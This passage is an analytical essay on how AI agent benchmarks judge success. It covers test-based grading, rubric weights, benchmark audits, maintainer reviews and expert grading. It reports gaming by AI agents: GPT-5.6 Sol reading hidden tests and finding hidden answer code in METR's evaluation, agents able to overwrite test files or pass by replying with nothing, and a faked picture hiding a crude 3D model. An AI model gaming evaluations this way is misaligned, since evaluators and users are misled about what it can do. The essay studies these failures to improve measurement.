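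The evaluators were more lenient about format. If a model's change was too badly formatted to apply to the code, they tried to repair the file automatically. In one setting, 302 of the 988 Claude 2 changes that they managed to apply had needed this repair. A stricter evaluator could have failed all 302, since programmers are expected to submit usable files.

The criterion leaves out how long or readable the code is, so the ugly fix would pass. It also leaves out any behaviour that the tests don't cover. A contributor wrote the tests to check one solution, which the project accepted, and the researchers use the same tests to judge all the others. Nobody at the project has accepted the model's change, and maintainers may well think less of it than the test results suggest.

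Jimenez and colleagues saw that this could be unfair when the accepted change introduced a new function. A test might call that function by name, and a model that chose a different name would fail. They considered such names arbitrary and thought even human developers might find these tasks impossible, so they searched the test logs for errors caused by missing names and removed the tasks where they found them.

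### Checking the end state

Other benchmarks leave the agent free to work in any way it likes and check only what it leaves behind. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline. The agent talks to a customer played by another AI model, reads and changes a database, and has to follow a written policy. The score for each attempt is

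r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Each is otherwise 0, so the agent must satisfy both conditions.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent succeeds if the return of the bottle is the only change it makes to the database and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

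Yao and colleagues admit that passing may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful conversation. For example, an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's policy by recording the return without asking the customer to confirm it. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that this kind of check also does not measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction, but keeps the check for simplicity and to make its results comparable with earlier ones.

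The researchers wrote the customers' instructions and the expected outcomes themselves. If a task could end in more than one way, they rewrote the instructions. For example, they had to specify how a customer preferred to pay, because a customer with no stated preference might answer differently each time. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with the model GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks it seldom or never passed. They argued that once a task had only one possible outcome, comparing databases could replace "subjective and noisy human judgments". The comparison does replace human judgement in grading, but only because the researchers had already judged what the policy and the customer's wishes together required.

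*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach to everyday computer use. Its 369 tasks include deleting Amazon's cookies from a web browser. When the agent stops, a script retrieves a file or some text from the computer and checks it against what the task required. The tasks vary so much that the researchers needed 134 checking functions, some of which can give partial credit. Nine computer science students, all co-authors, spent about 1,800 hours writing and checking the tasks and scripts. Two authors who had not written a given task then tried to complete it.

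Thirty of the OSWorld tasks are impossible, often because they involve a feature the software doesn't have, and the agent passes them by declaring them impossible. An agent that immediately declared every task impossible would therefore score 8.1%. GPT-4V scored 5.26% working from screenshots alone.

Evaluators can add some of what these checks miss to the success criterion. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a benchmark of business software in which each task specifies the changes the agent must and must not make, the policies it must follow and what it must discuss with the user. Such a list covers only the side effects that someone anticipated.

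### Weighted rubrics

A single pass or fail gives little information about work with many parts. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code from scratch. The OpenAI researchers ran each agent's code on a fresh machine and graded it against a rubric, which is a list of weighted requirements.

A PaperBench rubric is a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has replicated the paper, and each branch divides this into smaller requirements until a grader can simply mark each one as met or not met. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these smallest requirements in total. Every requirement above them gets the weighted average of the scores below it:

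S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where s is the score of each part and w is its weight. Suppose a simple rubric has only two parts, code and results. Agent A writes good code but reproduces few of the paper's results, while agent B does the opposite.

| | Code | Results | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
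| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Agent A scores higher whenever the weight on code is above 5/9 (about 0.56). Someone who wants code to build on has reason to use the first pair of weights, and someone who wants to know whether the paper's findings hold up has reason to use the second. The weights would not affect the ranking if one agent scored higher on both parts, so an evaluator can check whether a ranking depends on them.

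For PaperBench, two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors helped correct and complete it. The weights reflect each part's importance relative to its neighbours, not necessarily its difficulty. Starace and colleagues say that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid".

PaperBench's rubrics also reflect a choice about what kinds of requirement to include. PaperBench states that matching a paper's results is replication by definition, so a rubric could consist of results alone. But its rubrics also give credit for writing the right code and for running it, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve. Only 566 of the 8,316 smallest requirements, about 7%, concern results, although their share of the score depends on the weights.

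This decision can greatly affect the score. PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant, grades only the code. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on it, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same agent program. Starace and colleagues found that scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated.

"Agent A scored 0.69 relative to these weights" is still a plain conditional claim. But the weights don't follow from the task the way the criterion "the bug is gone" follows from a request to fix a bug. The instruction to replicate a paper doesn't specify how much a table of results is worth compared with a working program. A paper's author can make an informed judgement about which parts matter most, but another expert might not share it.

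### What an agent that did nothing scored

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up a checklist for finding faults in benchmarks like these. They consider an evaluation rigorous only if two equivalences hold:

the agent has the capability ⇔ it succeeds at the task ⇔ it gets a positive verdict

They call the first equivalence task validity and the second outcome validity. A benchmark lacks task validity if an agent can succeed through a shortcut that doesn't require the capability, and it lacks outcome validity if it marks incorrect work as successful.

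They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how their makers reported results.

In their most striking example, an agent that sends only empty replies passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. In these tasks, the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should recognise this and refuse, so the expected database is the original one. Empty replies also leave the database unchanged, so they pass. The resulting score is higher than the roughly 35% that an agent based on GPT-4o achieved on the whole set.

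Zhu and colleagues also measured the effects of other faults:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the files that contain the tests | An agent could score 100% without completing any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The test data vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 percentage points too high |
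| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | A delay command in the database log counts as an attack even if it never ran | 32.5% too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Graders accept irrelevant extra text, and accept empty replies on some tasks | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks only) | Websites changed after the benchmark came out, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 percentage points too low for one agent |

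These figures show how much a fault could distort a score, and the actual distortion was often smaller. For instance, Zhu and colleagues don't report that the agents on SWE-Lancer's leaderboard had overwritten the tests. But if an agent can get 38% on a customer service benchmark by staying silent, scores on that benchmark are weak evidence of skill at customer service unless its makers report that baseline alongside them.

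Some benchmark makers have since used the checklist on their own work. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a separate AI agent calculates every score on data that the tested agent can't reach, and another searches the transcripts for attempts to game the evaluation. According to the paper, its main remaining gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

### Correct fixes that failed

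In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, because some of the original tasks had vague issues or misleading tests. According to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), professional developers vetted the selection, with three annotations for each task. SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of coding ability.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop using the benchmark. It had audited 138 tasks that one of its models didn't reliably solve. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that 59.4% of them were flawed. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests relied on particular function names that the prompt didn't mention, and in 18.8% they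 checked for unrelated features from other pull requests.

Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove tasks that depended on unstated names, and the developers who vetted the selection had then looked for unfair tests, but both groups missed dozens of these tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) calls such tests "overspecified" and proposes a way to detect them.

The audit also found that several leading models could reproduce the exact fixes that the projects had accepted, which suggests that the models had seen those fixes in training. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too. For this audit, it had built a pipeline that flagged likely faults by reviewing the models' attempts and the records of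 their failures.

OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or about 16%. These made up 59.4% of the tasks it examined, but that rate should not be extended to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined tasks that a model had trouble with, and an unfair test is one cause of trouble.

An audit of failed attempts can reveal correct fixes that failed, but not wrong fixes that passed. Zhu and colleagues report that earlier researchers had looked for wrong fixes that passed, and found that agents could pass 26 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified (5.2%) without a correct fix.

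Suppose an agent passes 350 of the 500 tasks, a score of 70%. If it failed all 82 of the flawed tasks, leaving them out raises its score to 350/418, or 84%. If it instead passed all 26 of the other tasks with wrong fixes, counting those as failures lowers its score to 324/500, or 65%. An evaluator who made only one of these corrections could shift the score considerably without saying anything false about any task.

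### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A benchmark may have no broken tests and still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't properly measure the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviews construct validity in 445 articles about language-model benchmarks, all from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The reviewers warn that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading if a benchmark's tasks are only weakly linked to that ability, and they offer a checklist for designing new benchmarks.

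Auditors can also look for such problems statistically. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two ideas from the social sciences to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability give similar results, and discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities don't agree too closely. If scores on a coding benchmark correlated more strongly with scores on a general-knowledge quiz than with scores on other coding benchmarks, that would be a reason to doubt that the benchmark measured coding.

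As with Spearman's *g*, the correlation calculation is neutral, but the researcher has to decide beforehand which benchmarks should agree. A benchmark that rewards tidy code might correlate weakly with one that only runs tests, and the correlation won't show which is the better test of coding.

### What it means to call a test broken

Success at a SWE-bench task must mean something other than passing its tests, because OpenAI's auditors found correct fixes that fail them. The auditors could find these fixes only by comparing the tests with what the issue had asked for. Zhu and colleagues' checklist depends on the same distinction between succeeding at a task and getting a positive verdict. If the two were the same, every benchmark would automatically have outcome validity, yet seven out of ten had problems with it.

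An evaluator can try to keep purposes out of an evaluation by defining success as whatever the grading program reports, but then has no grounds for ever repairing the program. Benchmark makers do repair their grading programs, so they must mean something else by success.

The auditors were not necessarily approving or disapproving of anything. A laboratory that finds its thermometer reads two degrees too high has also checked an instrument against an outside standard, and that doesn't make temperature a matter of values. The comparison is imperfect because somebody decided what a SWE-bench task is for, whereas nobody decided what temperature is. An auditor therefore has to work out what that person wanted, but doesn't have to agree with it, as when cybersecurity experts confirmed Zhu and colleagues' corrections to CVE-Bench.

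### Repairing the test or the instructions

One could object that auditors don't need to think about purposes, because they compare the test with the instructions and correct the test wherever it departs from them.

This is a fair description of many repairs. Anyone can confirm that an issue omits a function name, or that a test checks a feature the issue never mentions. OSWorld's browser tasks broke because websites changed their layouts, and updating the scripts restores the original tasks. Auditors with different ideas about good software should agree about these cases.

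But an evaluator can fix a mismatch between two texts by changing either one. If a test requires a function name that the issue omits, the evaluator can rewrite the test to accept any name or add the name to the issue. Useful Machines, a blog that discussed OpenAI's audit, attributes the faults to the test design or the problem description, which leaves both repairs open. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customer's instructions until they fitted a single outcome, and Starace and colleagues gave agents an addendum that clarifies each paper. To choose between the repairs, an evaluator has to know what the task is for. Adding the name makes sense if the aim is to test whether a model can follow a detailed specification, but not if the aim is to test how it handles issues as people really write them.

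Missing tests are a bigger problem than unfair ones. Zhu and colleagues say that the tests in SWE-bench Verified can miss important edge cases, which are unusual inputs on which a fix goes wrong. An issue seldom lists every input that a fix has to handle. If someone reports that invoices due on 29 February are wrong, most people would expect a fix to work in every leap year, but they may disagree about whether it should also work for invoices from the nineteenth century. Someone who adds a test for those older invoices is adding a requirement that isn't in the issue.

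The case of the agent that does nothing is even harder to describe as a mismatch. The airline's policy forbade the change, the agent didn't make it, and the database was exactly as the researchers had specified. Zhu and colleagues object that the agent passed without knowing the airline's rules. Their objection depends on what the benchmark was meant to show about agents, which the customer's instructions don't cover.

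So the objection succeeds for faults that auditors can settle by reading, including most of those OpenAI reported in SWE-bench Verified. Where the instructions don't cover a case, the dispute between Fuller and Nagel about unforeseen cases applies again. The do-nothing agent fits Fuller's account, since Yao and colleagues plainly meant to test whether agents could follow policies. The nineteenth-century invoices fit Nagel's account better, because they probably require a new decision.

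### Tasks chosen because a program can score them

Evaluators can avoid many of these difficulties by choosing tasks that leave little room for judgement. But METR's designers acknowledge that automatic scoring limits how far a task can require the agent to make sensible value judgements.

Other benchmarks select tasks in the same way. Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 pull requests and kept 2,294, or about 2.5%. Each had to change the project's tests and make at least one test go from failing to passing. Rewriting a confusing routine to make it clearer, without changing what it does, won't make a failing test of its behaviour pass, so such work will rarely get into the benchmark. Starace and colleagues left out theoretical papers and papers that required new data from human participants. Yao and colleagues revised their customers' instructions until they saw no ambiguity left.

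There are good reasons for each of these choices, and none makes the verdicts on the remaining tasks less factual. But the choices remove much of what makes ordinary work difficult. A programmer often has to work out what a vague request means, or decide whether a quick repair now is worth more trouble later. A customer service worker has to know when an unusual request deserves an exception. An agent could be very good or very bad at making these judgements and get the same score on a benchmark that never requires them.

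An agent that fixes well-defined bugs may usually handle vague ones too, but a benchmark made up of well-defined bugs can't provide evidence of that. To find out, someone has to set tasks with no single right answer and decide which answers are good enough. GDPval, a test of professional tasks, and the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, rely on people to make that decision.

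## When people regrade the same work

Researchers can find out how much a verdict depends on the judge by having people regrade work that a program or another person has already graded. Since the work is the same, two judges who reach different verdicts must have used different criteria or applied the same criterion differently.

### Code that passed its tests but wasn't ready to merge

For METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, researchers gave 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had already resolved each issue in 20 minutes to four hours and had written tests for their solutions. The agent didn't see the tests.

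The agent passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed one attempt by hand for each of 15 issues. The reviewers judged whether the project could merge the agent's code into the main version of the program without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

The reviewers looked for five kinds of failure:

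| Failure | Share of the 11 attempts that failed the tests | Share of the 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below the project's standards | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting (automated style checks) or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

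Every attempt had at least three of these failures. Apart from the first row, the rates are similar in both columns, so a passing score was a poor guide to the other qualities. One of the four passing attempts also had a fault in its core functionality, so the reviewers disagreed with the test results about more than tidiness.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an attempt mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average to do the whole task.

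One of the tasks is much like the ugly fix in the invoice example. The agent had to write a function that cuts a piece of text without splitting an emoji in two. Its core code worked as well as the human version, but it was longer, repeated some checks unnecessarily and didn't use a function the project already had for part of the job. The work also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR thought someone could fix all this in 15 minutes.

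METR's own staff reviewed the attempts, and METR describes the repair times as very rough, subjective estimates. The sample of four passing attempts is also very small. Even if half of all passing attempts were mergeable, a reviewer would find none in a sample that size about 6% of the time.

### Asking the maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four active maintainers reviewed code for their own projects. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, which are all in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues, and 47 human-written patches for those issues, all of which the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who had written which patch, though it admits they might have guessed.

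The maintainers were to review as they normally would, but without the usual automated checks. METR also asked them to ignore the rule that a contribution should include its own tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write any.

METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. To check this, it showed them 31 such patches, covering 27 issues. The maintainers judged that only one issue had a valid patch that the tests had failed. OpenAI's audit found many unfair tests in the same benchmark, which seems to conflict with METR's result, but OpenAI had looked at tasks that a model had trouble with. METR's sample was small and not deliberately randomized.

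The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though every one had been good enough for the project at the time. METR therefore reported each model's result as a share of that baseline:

adjusted score = acceptance rate / 68%

A model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

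On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These two gaps imply roughly the following averages:

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| Adjusted | 58% | 33% | 24 points |

The choice of judge also strongly affects time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when METR used the test results, but about 8 minutes when it used the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

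METR doesn't claim that the agents can't write mergeable code. It thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the remaining problems, and it notes that the agents had one try each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. It says benchmarks remain useful for comparing models, but it objects to reading a score of 60% as meaning that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues.

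The study covers one benchmark and three of its twelve projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in it, and METR says later models might give different results. Maintainers' acceptance rates appeared to be rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence for this weakened when METR changed which models it included.

### How far to trust the adjustment

The 24 points that remain after the adjustment are good evidence that the maintainers found the AI patches worse. Maintainers also turned down a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so chance may explain many of their rejections of AI patches. The adjustment accounts for this because chance should affect human and AI patches alike.

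The size of the remaining gap is less certain because the baseline depends on only 47 human patches, of which the maintainers accepted about 32. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points.

Dividing by 68% also gives the right answer only if maintainers never accept a bad patch by mistake. Let q be the share of AI patches that are as good as the human ones, and f the rate at which maintainers accept the rest. The overall acceptance rate M is then

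M = 0.68q + f(1 − q)

and solving for q gives

q = (M − f) / (0.68 − f)

If M is 34% and f is zero, q is 50%, as in METR's example. But if maintainers accept one in ten of the worse patches, q is 24/58, or 41%, so the adjustment overstates the agents' performance.

Other factors make the comparison too harsh on agents. The human patches had already passed review before being merged, so human first drafts would probably have been accepted less than 68% of the time. Maintainers would also have been more likely to accept a patch they recognised as part of the project. METR's adjusted scores are best treated as rough corrections for strict reviewing, not as measurements of how agents compare with people.

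### Experts comparing finished work

Tests had already graded the code in METR's studies, but many kinds of professional work have no such test. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each based on work that a professional had done. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

Experts graded 220 of these tasks. A grader from the relevant occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The agent succeeds if the grader thinks its work is at least as good as the professional's. When the benchmark came out, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from an AI model, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally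 referred to itself by name.

To measure agreement between graders, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict H as 1 if the grader preferred the AI model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They then took the average, over pairs of graders who had judged the same work, of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A pair of graders scores 1 if they give the same verdict, 0 if they prefer opposite pieces of work, and 0.5 if one has a preference and the other calls a tie. The average score was 70.8%. Two graders who chose winners by tossing coins would average 50%, so the experts' agreement was well above chance, but it fell far short of the rule that two experts should independently reach the same verdict.

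Patwardhan and colleagues also showed other experts work by GPT-5 that the original grader had judged worse than the human's. In 23% of the new ratings, the expert thought GPT-5's work was better. In about 29%, the expert rated it bad or catastrophic. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the work was usable but the human's was better.

By subtraction, about 48% of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", so graders called the losing work usable or better in roughly 71% of their ratings. Suppose an agent wins or ties 40 of 100 comparisons, and 71% of its 60 losses are usable. Even if the graders agree about every piece of work, the agent's success rate is 40% if success means matching a professional but about 83% if it means producing something usable.

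Some of the graders' verdicts depended on appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. Two graders who notice the same errors could still consistently prefer different models if one cares more about layout.

AI graders don't remove the disagreement. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, by the same measure. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) also uses GDPval's tasks, with three small AI models from different companies as judges. Each judge saw a rubric as well as the work, but pairs of judges gave the same verdict in only 72.3% to 77.2% of cases.

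### Whether a client would accept the work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a more practical criterion to 240 freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and architectural plans. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job, and the work a human freelancer produced. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An agent automates a project if at least two of three evaluators judge that its work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did and that "a reasonable client" would accept it.

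The researchers first tried detailed rubrics for each project but found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They then told evaluators to judge from the client's point of view rather than by their own preferences. Evaluators also had to treat the freelancer's work as the standard, flaws included. If the freelancer had left out something minor, the agent could leave it out too.

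The "reasonable client" test is meant to have evaluators apply a standard without endorsing it. An evaluator who dislikes a logo can still judge that a client would accept it. But the client is imaginary, so evaluators have to decide what a reasonable one would tolerate, much as a jury decides what a reasonable person would have done.

Mazeika and colleagues revised the instructions and checked the evaluators' work until agreement was high, and with the final instructions it reached 94.4%. This figure can't show that evaluators share a standard for borderline work, because high agreement is easy when nearly all the work fails. The best agent in 2025 automated only 2.5% of the projects, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree on 0.97² + 0.03², or about 94%, of them. The researchers got better evidence by reviewing every acceptance themselves and rechecking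 50 randomly chosen comparisons, in which they found no wrongful rejections.

Agreement was lower when evaluators compared two agents' work and could prefer either one or neither. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, but preferred opposite agents in only 5.9% of cases. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as agents' work improves. Patwardhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in GDPval, where graders agreed most about the weakest models.

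Agents have improved since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, gives automation rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The agents also had better tools than in 2025, including a second agent that criticised each piece of work before submission, so better models may not account for the whole increase. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) say the tasks in both the Remote Labor Index and GDPval are well defined and fairly self-contained. They think even high scores wouldn't mean agents could take over whole digital professions.

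The Center for AI Safety also regraded the newer models' work with an AI judge. It set the judge's threshold so that its acceptance rate on four earlier agents matched the human rate of 3.3%, and then used the same threshold for two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did, but greatly overestimated how often the newer ones succeeded. One project, in which GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it, shows how a judge can be misled. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

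When one judge notices the faked picture and another misses it, they disagree because of what they saw, not because they have different values or different ideas of what the client wanted. It is worth checking that both judges noticed the same facts before attributing a disagreement to values.

### Why maintainers reject patches that projects have merged

METR's maintainers turned down about 15 of the 47 human patches. There are at least three possible explanations:

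- Noise. The same maintainer might accept a patch on Monday and reject it on Friday.
- A vague standard. Maintainers may want the same things from a patch, but "good enough to merge" doesn't settle every borderline case, as "bald" doesn't in Nagel's discussion of negligence.
- Different values. One maintainer may care most about readable code, while another would put up with clumsy code that fixes the bug sooner.

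METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable. The human patches averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them scored at least 80%, so the maintainers probably didn't think the patches they rejected were mostly worthless. METR concludes that maintainers' subjectivity plays some role in the last stage of acceptance. A strict maintainer and a lenient one could both call a patch 90% finished, and only the strict one might insist on the last 10%. Their decisions could differ because they have different values or because they have only a vague idea of where to stop.

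The difference between the human and AI patches remained under a more lenient standard. When METR counted a patch as successful if it made at least 80% of the progress needed, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores. So strictness about finishing touches probably doesn't explain the main result.

The study's conditions may also explain some of the rejections. The maintainers were looking at old issues without their usual automated checks, and a project's standards may have changed since it merged the original patch.

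The data can't distinguish between these explanations because only one maintainer reviewed each patch. If every human patch had a 68% chance of acceptance at each review, a second review would match the first only about 56% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²). If maintainers instead always accepted the same 68% of patches and rejected the rest, the two reviews would always match. METR would have observed a 68% acceptance rate in both cases.

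The adjusted gap was also much larger for pytest (43 points) than for Sphinx (23) or scikit-learn (18). This may mean that pytest has stricter standards, but its only reviewer may instead be stricter than most of the project's maintainers. The agents may also have written worse patches for pytest.

A study that could separate the explanations would need repeated reviews. Several maintainers of the same project would review the same patches, and then review them again months later without seeing their earlier decisions. Next, they would agree on a written standard and review another set of patches under it. Roughly, one would expect the following:

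| Main cause | One maintainer, same patch twice | Two maintainers, no written standard | Two maintainers, written standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | often disagrees with their earlier verdict | often disagree | still often disagree |
| Vague standard | mostly consistent, except on borderline patches | disagree on borderline patches | mostly agree |
| Different values | consistent | disagree in a regular pattern | agree only if they can settle on a standard |

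The last two rows could look alike, since maintainers with different values might accept a compromise and then apply it faithfully. To tell them apart, the researchers should ask each maintainer beforehand how much qualities such as readability, documentation and speed matter. If the maintainer who cares most about documentation is also the one who rejects badly documented patches, values are affecting the verdicts. The researchers should also have maintainers record plain facts about each patch, such as whether it handles a certain input, to find disagreements that arise because someone missed something.

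How evaluators should report results depends on why reviewers disagree. If the cause is noise, they can average over more reviewers, and if the standard is vague, they can make it more exact. But if maintainers want different things, the average of their verdicts may not match what any of them wants, so it would be better to report each maintainer's acceptance rate separately.

### Whether "mergeable" belongs to the task

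All this holds only if maintainers are judging the task the agent was given. The issues describe a bug to fix or a feature to add, but a project may have other reasons to reject a patch. If those reasons aren't part of the task, an agent whose patch was rejected for them still succeeded.

METR's maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't resolve the issue, because it broke other code or because of its quality. The first reason plainly concerns the task. The second probably does too, since nobody who reports a bug wants a new one elsewhere, and SWE-bench itself tests for broken features. A rejection for either reason means the tests missed a failure. Code quality is harder to classify, because a person who reports a bug may only want it gone, while the project's maintainers have to work with the code for years.

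The agent's instructions settle some of this. In the August study, METR told the agent to run the project's linting steps if there were any, so an attempt that skipped them failed to follow the instructions. METR didn't explicitly mention documentation, but it told the agent to submit a pull request and to search the project for relevant context. An experienced developer would probably infer from this that the usual documentation was part of the job. In the March study, METR dropped the requirement to include tests because it thought that requirement was unfair to the agents, but it let maintainers apply their other standards. METR had to decide which standards counted, and a different choice would have changed the scores.

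Whether code must be mergeable to count as a success depends on how the evaluator describes the task. The project's style rules don't matter if the task is to make a bug go away, but they do if the task is to write a pull request for scikit-learn, because a pull request that the project has good reason to reject has failed at its purpose. An evaluator can choose either task, but a score on the first is weak evidence about performance on the second. METR makes this complaint about how people read SWE-bench scores.

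Sometimes it is unclear even what the project's maintainers want. In another of METR's examples, the agent had to write a function that does something to each item in a list. Unlike the human's version, which returned nothing, the agent's returned the list and skipped missing items. The instructions and tests covered neither point, and METR's reviewer couldn't tell which behaviour was right. Only the maintainers could decide, and they might not have done so until somebody asked.

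Standards also differ between projects. METR notes that stdlib-js and hypothesis are large, mature projects with hundreds of contributors, and need unusually strict rules about documentation and style. A small project might merge code that they would reject. METR adds that open-source standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code. So whether a patch is mergeable depends on the project and on when it is submitted.

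Employers also have their own standards. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to human staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including two later ones, met Epoch's standard for an employee. Another employer may have no reason to care whether work meets Epoch's standard, even if Epoch's judgement is correct.

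Outsiders can apply such a standard without agreeing with it. METR's staff in the August study didn't maintain stdlib-js, but they could mark an attempt down for poor documentation whether or not they thought the project's rules were sensible. That is a characterizing judgement in Nagel's sense. Maintainers are in a different position because their decisions partly determine the project's standards. When a maintainer rejects a clumsy patch that no written rule forbids, they may be applying a standard the project already has, but they may also be setting a new one.

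## Cases in which evaluators had to rule on cheating and forbidden means

Evaluators sometimes have to judge how an agent produced its work as well as the work itself, because an agent can get a passing score by a method the task forbade. Their ruling can greatly change the evaluation's result, as METR reported in June 2026 after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

### Three time horizons from one set of runs

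METR set out to estimate the model's time horizon from its usual suite of tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent normally makes six attempts at each task. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and its own staff to look for possible cheating. Several human reviewers then check the suspicious runs and decide how to score them.

METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task "within the expected evaluation constraints". It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task, the model obtained information about hidden tests. In another, it found hidden code that contained the expected answer.

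METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, but it also worked out what the time horizon would be under two other rules:

| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The model did the same things in every row. Under the first rule, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. Under the third, it seems far ahead of both, though a fair comparison would need their scores under that rule too.

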